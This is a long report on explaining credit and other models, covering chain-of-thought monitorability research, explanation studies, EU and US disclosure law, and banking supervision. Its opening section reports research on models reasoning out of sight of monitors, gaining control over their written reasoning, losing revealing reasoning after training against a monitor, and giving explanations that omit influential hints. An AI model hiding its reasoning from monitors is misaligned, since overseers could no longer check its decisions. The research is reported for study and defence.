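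A model's architecture can also affect how much its written reasoning reveals. According to press reports that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly. That would weaken the scratch-paper argument, because a looped network can perform more steps before it has to write anything. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought the model reasoned less in visible text.

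The evidence on the second measure has changed within a year. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little control over their chains of thought, which was reassuring. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, observes that Google's Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's, and that nobody knew how much Gemini 3.1 Pro had when it was released because the test for measuring it didn't exist yet.

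OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, because a model that doesn't need written reasoning may still write an honest account, and one that can control its reasoning may never use this ability to hide anything. Still, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

Training can also work in the opposite direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, which for reasoning *R* and output *Y* is

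*I*(*R*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *R*).

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and *H*(*Y* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a bank approves half its applicants, the uncertainty about a decision is one bit. If a reader can always infer the decision from the reasoning, the reasoning removes all of that uncertainty.

Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models that had not been degraded, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning. The sentence "I will refuse this applicant" also provides the full bit without giving a reason, so a bank that used this method would want to check for such announcements. They don't account for all the reported gains, since the reasoning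 also became more relevant to the final answer.

### Can people predict a model better from what it writes?

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped people predict what the model will do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Participants saw a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the answer given by a "robot", which was really GPT-4. They then predicted its answer to a changed question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, they also saw the robot's explanation. The instructions told them to predict the robot's answer rather than give their own.

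The explanations improved people's predictions. Hong and Roth also ran a larger version with two language models as judges. Seeing a chain of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by 15. Justifications that the explained model wrote after answering can't have contributed to the answer, but they helped just as much, with gains of 32 and 16 points. Readers may benefit mainly from seeing which facts the model treats as true. If the robot writes that cheetahs reach 110 kilometres an hour, its answer about the sports car is easy to guess whether or not it used that number.

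The hint experiments show a limit to this kind of usefulness. If a hint changed the answer but the explanation doesn't mention the hint, a reader will probably predict, wrongly, that the model would give the same answer without it. The explanation then fails in the cases where the validator most needs it.

Results with language models as judges also need careful interpretation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) examined experiments in which language models stand in for human subjects and predict how a text classifier will label new examples. The classifier had got half the test examples wrong, so a judge that always gave the right label would score 50%. On several datasets, judges that had seen no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behaviour scored above 70%. They must have matched at least 40% of its errors, since 0.5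 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Apparently they were solving the task themselves and being misled by the same examples. Adding explanations made only a small difference.

Poché and colleagues showed that hiding the names of the categories creates another shortcut. Replacing "surgeon" with "Class 0" is meant to make the judge learn what the classifier does, but an explanation can just associate Class 0 with the word "surgeon". They wrote such an explanation, and it beat every other explanation of its type that they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including an uninformative explanation like this one in every experiment for comparison, using several judges, and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes.

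Hong and Roth compared predictions with and without explanations, which partly controls for what the judges already knew. But the gain from explanations varied with the judge and with how the researchers changed the questions, so the results from human participants are better evidence that explanations help people.

### Training a network to be readable inside

Another approach is to train a model so that its computation is easier to read. In an ordinary network, a unit receives signals from thousands of others, which makes it hard to tell what any one connection contributes. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI described transformers trained with most weights held at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections.

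The researchers gave the networks small tasks in Python code. In one, the network had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. They then removed as much of the network as they could while it still did the task. What remained was small enough to understand. One part detects a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a third copies the result to the place where the text ends. This circuit did the task by itself, and the network failed without it.

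The sparse networks needed roughly a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. Larger networks combined ability and readability better, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They explained a handful of simple behaviours, such as matching quotation marks, and a model that assesses loan applications would need to do far more. Still, the result shows that a training method can give a neural network parts that satisfy Lipton's looser test, under which each part makes sense separately. The number of non-zero weights is a helpful measure here because the networks being compared have the same form.

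### What "it is a neural network" leaves undecided

A bank that knows only that a model is a neural network can infer that some questions about its decisions may take impractically long to answer exactly, but not whether the model's written reasons will mention what influenced a decision or whether anyone could follow its internal circuits. To learn that, the bank would have to ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalized the written reasoning, how well the model performs without writing out its reasoning, and whether training restricted the network's connections. Few banks could find this out on their own about a model they bought.

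Validators can still run the hint test on their own applications, however. A validator could add a sentence about the applicant's neighbourhood to a thousand old files, count how many decisions change, and read the reasoning in those cases. The count shows the sentence's influence even when the reasoning doesn't mention it. The test only detects influences that somebody thought to plant, and the bank would have to repeat it whenever the developer retrains the model, since the new version's reasoning could be much less informative even if the architecture is the same.

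## What the law requires people to be told about automated decisions

The law sets a minimum for what a bank must tell an applicant it refuses, however the bank builds its model. In the EU, the leading case on this minimum concerns a €10-a-month phone contract.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer known in the proceedings as CK. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as unable to afford the €10 payment.

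CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has consented. Even then, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

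The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information. The company went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in 2019. It still told her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough information. She had a score that showed very good credit and a statement that the company had given certain data about her "equal weighting". Neither matched the assessment that had lost her the contract.

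CK sued again, and a Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought the company had to disclose at least:

- the personal data it had processed, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

With this information, CK could have recalculated her score and worked out which changes would have raised it. The expert also wanted her to get a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so she could check whether the company was telling the truth. The Viennese court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR requires this much disclosure.

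### What the explanation has to contain

Scholars had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its non-binding preamble. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making mechanism works and of its result. The court reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

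The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used those data. "Procedure" here most naturally means the steps the finished model runs on one applicant, since the Court linked the procedure to obtaining a specific result from her data. A bank therefore wouldn't satisfy the Court by describing its training algorithm.

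The Court ruled that a company can't just hand over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or just describe every step of the decision in detail, because neither answer is concise and intelligible enough.

A bank can therefore use an interpretable model and still break the law. A validator may find a logistic regression with forty carefully engineered inputs easy to read, but an applicant who received the forty weights by post probably wouldn't. She probably wouldn't find a printout of a decision tree path with forty conditions easy to read either. Izza and colleagues found such a path in a tree for thyroid disease. The small loan rule is simple enough that the bank could probably send it to the refused applicant. A letter could tell her that she got 4 points for her clean record and 1 for her home, but needed 6.

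A company must explain an automated decision even if its model is complicated, but the judgment doesn't prohibit complicated models or prescribe a class of model. The Court said the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which works for any class of model and which a bank can check by running its model again.

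The law therefore restricts learning methods indirectly. If a company can't find out enough about its model to give a truthful explanation, it can't use the model for such decisions without breaching its duty to explain them.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person gets to see.

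This arrangement also partly addresses the problem that CK might receive a false explanation, because an authority that has the formula can compare it with what the company told her. The Court didn't give her a general right to everything she would need to recalculate her score, but she has a separate right to check that the company's data about her are correct.

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers. The authority warned that a general description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, because the explanation has to address the person's own case. It added that it could fine companies that failed to comply.

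### When a credit score counts as a decision

Credit bureaus often argue that they only calculate a score and that the bank or shop makes the decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. National courts have since had to work out what a person must prove.

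An Austrian case concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had requested in 2019. The company could automatically refuse to let customers with poor scores pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court thought this possibility was enough to give him a right to an explanation. Austria's supreme administrative court set that ruling aside because nobody had established that a particular decision had been made about him and had affected him (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

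German courts disagreed about how much a claimant had to show. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth presumed that the score was decisive if the business paid the credit bureau for its services. In *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), the appeal court OLG Bamberg held that the automated decision must have a direct legal effect without anyone else stepping in and taking responsibility for it, so producing or passing on a score isn't enough.

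Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four SCHUFA cases on 21 October 2026 and made it easier for claimants to establish that a score was decisive. As Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, a person has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. SCHUFA can't do so just by pointing out that banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, because this doesn't show how much weight they give the score in practice.

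Whether somebody gets an explanation therefore depends on how a business used the score, not on how complicated the model is. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it shows only to the person concerned. If that is true, the GDPR doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of how SCHUFA calculated it.

### What SCHUFA has to explain

In 2023, SCHUFA sent a letter to the claimant in one of the four cases. It listed the scores that businesses had received about him over twelve months, with a rating between "++" and "–" for each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history. His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for inquiries from the same bank, and SCHUFA didn't explain the difference in the letter.

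According to Pfitzer, the Federal Court held that such a letter is inadequate if the score was decisive. SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind its ratings, how it weighs the types of data against each other, and anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores. It doesn't have to provide a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weighting would reveal a protected algorithm.

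SCHUFA nevertheless won its appeals for now. The Dresden appeal court must hear the cases again because it had considered it irrelevant whether the scores harmed the claimants. The Federal Court also found parts of the Dresden order too vague, including one that required SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that influence the score "most strongly". This phrase is ambiguous to data scientists too, because the input with the most effect per unit may not be the one that adds most to a particular score.

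The duty to explain weights is easiest to meet with a linear model, or with an additive model whose curves show what each input contributes. It's harder if the inputs interact, because an input such as income then has no single weight. A company could explain one interaction in a sentence, but a neural network may contain thousands. The German ruling doesn't ban such networks, but a lender that must explain its weighting has a good reason to prefer an additive model.

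The Federal Court held that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is, so an applicant can find out how a score was produced without learning whether it predicts anything.

### Does a post-hoc explanation describe what the bank "actually applied"?

The phrase "actually applied" mattered in CK's case. Dun & Bradstreet had told her about a result that it said came from weighting her data equally, but its actual assessment had produced a different result. The Court held that the company must explain the difference and describe how it arrived at the actual result, so a company can't describe a simpler procedure in place of the one it used.

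On a strict reading, this would exclude many post-hoc explanations. For instance, the bank didn't use LIME's small linear model to refuse the loan. An attribution can also mislead the refused applicant about which data the bank used. If the bank stores the small loan rule as a tree, the tree refuses her without checking her home, but SHAP still counts her home in her favor, so she might conclude that the bank considered it.

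On a looser reading, an explanation describes what the bank applied if its statements about how the model treats this person are true. The Court's remark about different data supports this reading, since a counterfactual describes no steps of the calculation. But the applicant can't learn from "with a stable job, you would have got the loan" that the bank also looked at her record and income, so the bank would probably have to add a list of the data it used.

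Legal scholars had taken both sides before the judgment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) that counterfactuals could help people understand a decision, contest it and see what to change for a different result, without describing the model's internals. Bordt, Finck and colleagues were much more sceptical in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), because a company and the person it refuses often have opposing interests. Since there are many ways to compute an explanation and often no single right one, the company can choose one that suits it.

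In *Explaining credit scores*, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025) note that counterfactual techniques work for any type of model and usually reveal too little for anyone to reconstruct the model, which protects trade secrets. However, they worry that the scoring company will choose the examples that make it look best. Suppose a model would have approved an applicant if she had owed $5,000 less or had lived in a different postcode. The company could mention only the debt. Its explanation would be true, but she would have no reason to suspect that her postcode mattered.

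They also criticize the Court for treating the formula as useless because consumers can't understand it, since an expert could use it to produce a simpler account or to help the applicant challenge the decision. They propose a neutral body, probably public, that would have access to the model and produce standardized explanations on request.

The Court said only that the Viennese court could find counterfactuals sufficient, which is more cautious than Langenbucher and Bauer's reading of the judgment, that counterfactuals "will be transparent enough". The German ruling also requires an explanation of the weighting, so a German credit bureau that provided only counterfactuals would be taking a risk.

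The looser reading fits the judgment better, because the Court rejected a full description of the steps and accepted counterfactuals as a possible answer. But that reading doesn't make every post-hoc explanation acceptable, because an approximation such as LIME's may misdescribe the model that made the decision, and the applicant has no way to tell.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR covers personal data and applies even if a committee of loan officers wrote the scoring rule. The AI Act of 2024 covers AI systems, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. The points 4, 3, 2 and 1 could therefore fall under the Act if a training algorithm found them, but not if the committee did. The origin of a rule matters here only for deciding whether the Act applies.

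The Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Two of its articles concern explanations:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The developer must also supply instructions, which cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output.
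- Article 86 gives a person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. They must cover the role of the AI system in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

If a bank buys a scoring system, Article 13 of the EU AI Act protects the bank and Article 86 protects the loan applicant. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so it matters most when a loan officer makes the decision with the help of a score. Article 22 of the GDPR may not cover such decisions, because they aren't based solely on automated processing.

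Article 13 comes closest to regulating the learning method, because it concerns how developers design the system, but it doesn't require an interpretable model. A developer could try to comply by adding post-hoc explanations to a neural network, provided the bank can use them to interpret the output. What counts as "sufficiently transparent" remains open.

The EU has also postponed Article 13. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, 2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and covers credit assessment, among other uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the regulation delays the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. These sections were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and from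 2 August 2028 to AI in products subject to EU safety law. Article 13 is in one of these sections, so it doesn't yet bind the developers of credit models.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in a different chapter, and *Digital Omnibus AI* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026) notes that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 didn't change. This suggests that applicants can already use Article 86. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Until a court settles this, an applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

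### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons since long before anyone used neural networks for credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. Unlike the GDPR's duty, this one also applies when a human makes the decision.

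The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons a lender gives for denying credit must accurately describe the factors it actually considered, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. A letter that gives "length of employment" as a reason can therefore be lawful even if it doesn't mention how long would have been enough.

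For scoring systems, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Another compares her with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The two can give different answers, as the small loan rule shows if all sixteen kinds of applicant are equally common and the second comparison uses only those who scored exactly 6:

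| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| High income | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stable job | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Owns a home | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Her income is the main reason in the first comparison and her job in the second. The differences from the average of all applicants are exactly the SHAP values for her score.

Both comparisons assume that each factor has its own points, as in a linear or additive model. Factors in a neural network don't have their own points, so a lender needs another method, such as feature attribution. The commentary allows other methods if they give substantially similar results, but that similarity can be hard to show when neither comparison applies to the model.

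In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took the view that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The agency also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of these explanations. The circular came closer to restricting learning methods than anything in Regulation B itself, but the agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025.

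In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB warned lenders against relying on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms. A reason from the list suffices only if it is specific and was a principal reason for refusing credit. For example, if an algorithm refused someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not suffice. Steptoe, a law firm, reports that many of the documents the CFPB withdrew in May 2025 interpreted the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, as the circular does, so lenders should check the circular's status before citing it.

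Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models, even though the agency has withdrawn its guidance on what this means for machine learning. A court may interpret the requirement as strictly as the agency did, or more leniently.

### The duties side by side

None of these laws requires lenders to use a particular class of model. They differ in who receives the explanation and how much it must contain.

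| Duty | Who receives the explanation | Content | Does the text restrict the learning method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person subject to a solely automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in intelligible form | No, but complexity is no excuse for failing to explain |
| AI Act, Article 13 (for credit scoring, from 2 December 2027) | The organisation that uses the system, such as a bank | Instructions and the information it needs to interpret the output | Not by model class, but the design must make the output interpretable for the user |
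| AI Act, Article 86 (current application to credit scoring unclear) | A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | An applicant who is refused credit, whether by a human or a model | The specific principal reasons | No, but the lender must be able to identify the actual reasons |

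## What supervisors in finance, aviation and medicine ask of a model

Consumer law gives an applicant a right to an explanation only after a bank has made a decision about her. Supervisors can question a model before the bank uses it, and they look at the model as a whole. Their guidance is therefore more relevant than consumer law to deciding which learning methods suit which uses.

### Rules that assume somebody understands the model

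Capital models are the hardest case. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, or capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Riskier loans require more of it, and supervisors let some banks estimate the risk with their own models. A bank whose model underestimates the risk can get by with less capital, so it has little incentive to look for that kind of mistake. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was planning to allow such models. It warned that a "black box" that bank staff didn't understand well would give no confidence in the results.

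Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors. They reviewed guidance on *model risk management* from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused. Many of the documents don't mention explainability, but it is implicit in their requirements. Under this guidance, directors should understand the bank's models well enough to challenge them, and developers should write down each model's theory, assumptions and logic. Independent validators should judge whether the model is conceptually sound, that is, whether its design makes sense for its purpose.

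It is hard to do any of this for a network with millions of weights. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the paper, concludes that applying these rules strictly would effectively prohibit the most advanced models.

Under the guidance, banks should also rate their models by risk and check the riskier ones more often and more thoroughly. More complex models get higher ratings. If a bank could predict defaults on the same mortgages with either twelve additive curves or a neural network, the network would get the higher rating, and validators would have to look harder at the model they are less able to understand. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that the rules make explainability more relevant for the models that lack it. The stricter treatment is reasonable, though, because a supervisor has more to fear from a model that nobody can read. But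 extra checks help only if validators can carry them out. They can run the network on thousands more cases, but reviewing it more often won't give them a readable account of its logic.

Capital models also have to give results that are "plausible and intuitive". Two Dutch supervisors, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, note that an AI model's unintuitive results can turn out to be better estimates than those of traditional models. Two earlier examples show why this requirement is difficult. The house-price model's negative weight for the number of rooms looked wrong, but it was correct because the model already included floor area. The pneumonia model also looked wrong when it gave asthma patients a lower risk, and in that case the result was dangerous. An unintuitive result is therefore a good reason to investigate a model before deciding whether to reject it.

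### A threshold that depends on the use

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues treat explainability as a matter of degree, so the degree they would require depends on what the bank uses the model for. An internal chatbot would need less explainability than a system that affects customers. The strictest standards would apply where the bank must justify decisions to customers or regulators, or where a wrong output could be very expensive.

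Switzerland's financial supervisor, FINMA, examined explainability in greater depth where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, auditors or FINMA itself. It wanted to understand what drives an application's results or how the application behaves under different conditions. A bank can investigate this for any model by running it.

For critical decisions, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could require inherently explainable models, or at least sufficiently informative explanation techniques for black boxes. They would consider requiring several techniques, since one may not be enough. Their examples of inherently interpretable models, decision trees and generalized additive models, are hard to reconcile with the limit of about seven rules that they also cite. The small loan tree just meets that limit, but a tree with a thousand leaves far exceeds it and still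 belongs to an approved class. A supervisor who adopted the suggestion would do better to limit the size of models than to list acceptable classes.

They also suggest making developers justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. More controversially, they would consider waiving part of the explainability standard for a complex model if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The waiver would cover only models that fall slightly short of the standard, and the bank would need other safeguards:

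- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results;
- continuous monitoring of its outputs, with more human oversight and better control of the data;
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations;
- for uses with a large potential impact, readiness to stop using the model quickly if it turns out to be flawed.

CDBF remarks that it is unclear how small the shortfall has to be. For capital models, showing that a complex model performs better is a bigger problem. Such a model has to work in a severe recession, but a bank with fifteen years of loan records may have only one recession in its data. A complex model could clearly beat a simple one in ordinary years and do worse in a recession. Testing both models on invented recession scenarios helps only a little, because the bank doesn't know how many borrowers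 would have defaulted in them. It can see where the models disagree but not which one is right.

### Limiting what a bank gains from an opaque model

For capital models, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk and certain loans, or they could apply a stricter *output floor*. A floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Leaving out some details, the bank uses

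max(model's figure, *f* × standard figure),

where the standard figure comes from a method that the supervisor prescribes, and the current Basel rules set *f* at 72.5%.

Suppose the standard method values a bank's loans at €100 million after adjusting for risk, and the bank's own model gives €60 million. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need €8 million of capital under the standard method and €4.8 million under its own model. The current floor raises the €4.8 million to €5.8 million. If supervisors set *f* at 90% for models that are hard to explain, the bank would need €7.2 million.

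The floor works without anyone understanding the model, because the bank in this example must hold at least €7.2 million in capital however badly the model underestimates the risk. The stricter floor also cuts the saving from using the model from €2.2 million to €0.8 million, which gives the bank a reason to prefer a model it can explain. But the protection depends on the quality of the standard method, and it doesn't help an applicant whom the model wrongly rates as a bad risk. A floor can therefore replace explainability only where the supervisor's main worry is too little capital.

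### Guidance that affects the choice of method

The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area and goes further than most supervisors. It added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models, published on 28 July 2025. It expects models that use machine learning to be adequately explainable and their performance to justify their complexity. According to *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, a later update kept both expectations.

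Under the second expectation, whether a learning method is acceptable depends on the alternatives. In the heart-attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, a tabular foundation model scored 0.001 higher than an additive model on the accuracy measure. A bank with a result like that would struggle to justify the foundation model. On another portfolio, the same foundation model might be better by several percentage points and much easier to defend. The bank therefore has to train a simpler model as well, because it can't tell from a description of the method whether the added complexity is justified.

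The comparison also needs a measure that suits the application. The heart-attack study measured how well each model ranks people by risk, but a capital model has to get the probabilities themselves about right. If a model doubled every borrower's estimated probability of default, the ranking would stay the same, but the capital calculation would be badly wrong.

Insurance supervisors give firms more choice. In 2025, their international association published guidance on AI, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarize. Under this guidance, insurers could use only simple, explainable systems, use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models, or use complex ones only with tools such as LIME or Shapley values. Where the risks are high or those tools have limitations, they could consider a simpler model. If a very complex system can't be explained as well as desired, they should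 consider safeguards such as human oversight and better data management.

Using a complex model as a challenger is probably the most attractive of these options. If the complex model does much better than the traditional one, the insurer knows the traditional model is missing something and can look for it. Customers still get prices from a model the insurer can explain. The guidance doesn't specify when an insurer should switch to a simpler model and when safeguards are enough, so two insurers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same network.

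When a firm buys a model, Japan's guidance accepts that validation may have to rely on the best information available. The American guidance of 2011 allowed banks to rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which measures how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter, and says a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if it doesn't fully understand the model.

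The Emirati rule doesn't depend on the model class. A vendor's scorecard with secret weights fails it just as a neural network does, and secrecy may affect an applicant or validator in the same way as complexity. But the rule's standard, "fully understood", is very demanding. If explainability is a matter of degree, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think, hardly any complicated model will meet it. A strict supervisor could use it to exclude every language model on the market, since even their developers don't fully understand them.

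### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for not following it, but the agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of the law or unsafe practices.

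Validators are still supposed to assess conceptual soundness, which covers a model's design, its main assumptions, the choice of data and the tests run during development. But the agencies don't expect them to examine the theory behind every model. The agencies write that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models.

Benchmarking can replace some of this understanding, but not all of it. Suppose a validator compares a neural network's estimates with those of a simple scorecard. If they agree on nearly every loan, she has some assurance that the network behaves sensibly, though the bank may then have little reason to use it. If they disagree on 500 loans, she knows which loans to examine but not which model is right. Later defaults will provide some evidence, but until then she still needs to understand why the network treats those borrowers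 differently.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The small loan rule is probably not a model in this sense if a committee of loan officers made up the points 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the bank derived the points by logistic regression, the rule has a statistical theory behind it, though a supervisor might still consider it too simple to count. Whether the guidance applies can therefore depend on how a rule was made, as with the EU's AI Act.

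In its 2026 bulletin *Model Risk Management*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew a 2021 handbook that dealt with explainability more directly. That handbook, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cited in September 2025, called for a decision on whether a model was explainable enough for its use if the model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate. The new guidance treats interpretability measures as one option among several.

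Neither document covers generative AI or AI agents, which the agencies describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". An American bank therefore has guidance on validating an ensemble of boosted trees but none written for a language model that reads applicants' bank statements, although the language model is harder to explain. The agencies still expect the bank to choose suitable controls for such systems. In April, they also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

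### How well British firms understand their AI

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. AI was in use at 86% of the firms, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported.

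Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 77% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI they had developed themselves, but only 24% had deep knowledge of third-party AI. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances. Third-party products accounted for 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly important, up from 35% in 2024.

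If the Emirati rule applied to these firms, and "fully understood" meant at least deep knowledge, roughly three-quarters of them would have trouble justifying the AI they buy. Secrecy alone can't explain the difference between 77% and 24%, because firms may mostly build small models for particular tasks and buy large language models, which are harder to understand even with full access.

The percentages are also self-reported. In the experiments with users, people often felt they understood a model when tests showed they didn't. A firm has an additional reason to be optimistic when its supervisor is asking. Firms have little reason to exaggerate their ignorance, so the 24% is more informative than the 77%.

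Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that, in the 2024 survey of 118 firms, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues link this to third-party models. It is hard to say whether understanding has improved, because the regulators caution against direct comparisons with earlier surveys, which had different respondents and a different scope.

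Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that banks and insurers told the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's supervisory arm, at meetings in late 2025 that they saw no immediate need for rules specific to AI. Yet in the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents said they had difficulty applying the existing principles of model risk management to vendors' models. More explanation techniques won't solve this if the vendor doesn't let the bank examine the model.

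### Aviation: what the human has to do

EASA, the EU Aviation Safety Agency, classifies AI systems by the role of the person using them. The same four levels can be applied to lending:

| Level | Relationship between AI and human in aviation | Comparable use in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | A program sorts archived loan files |
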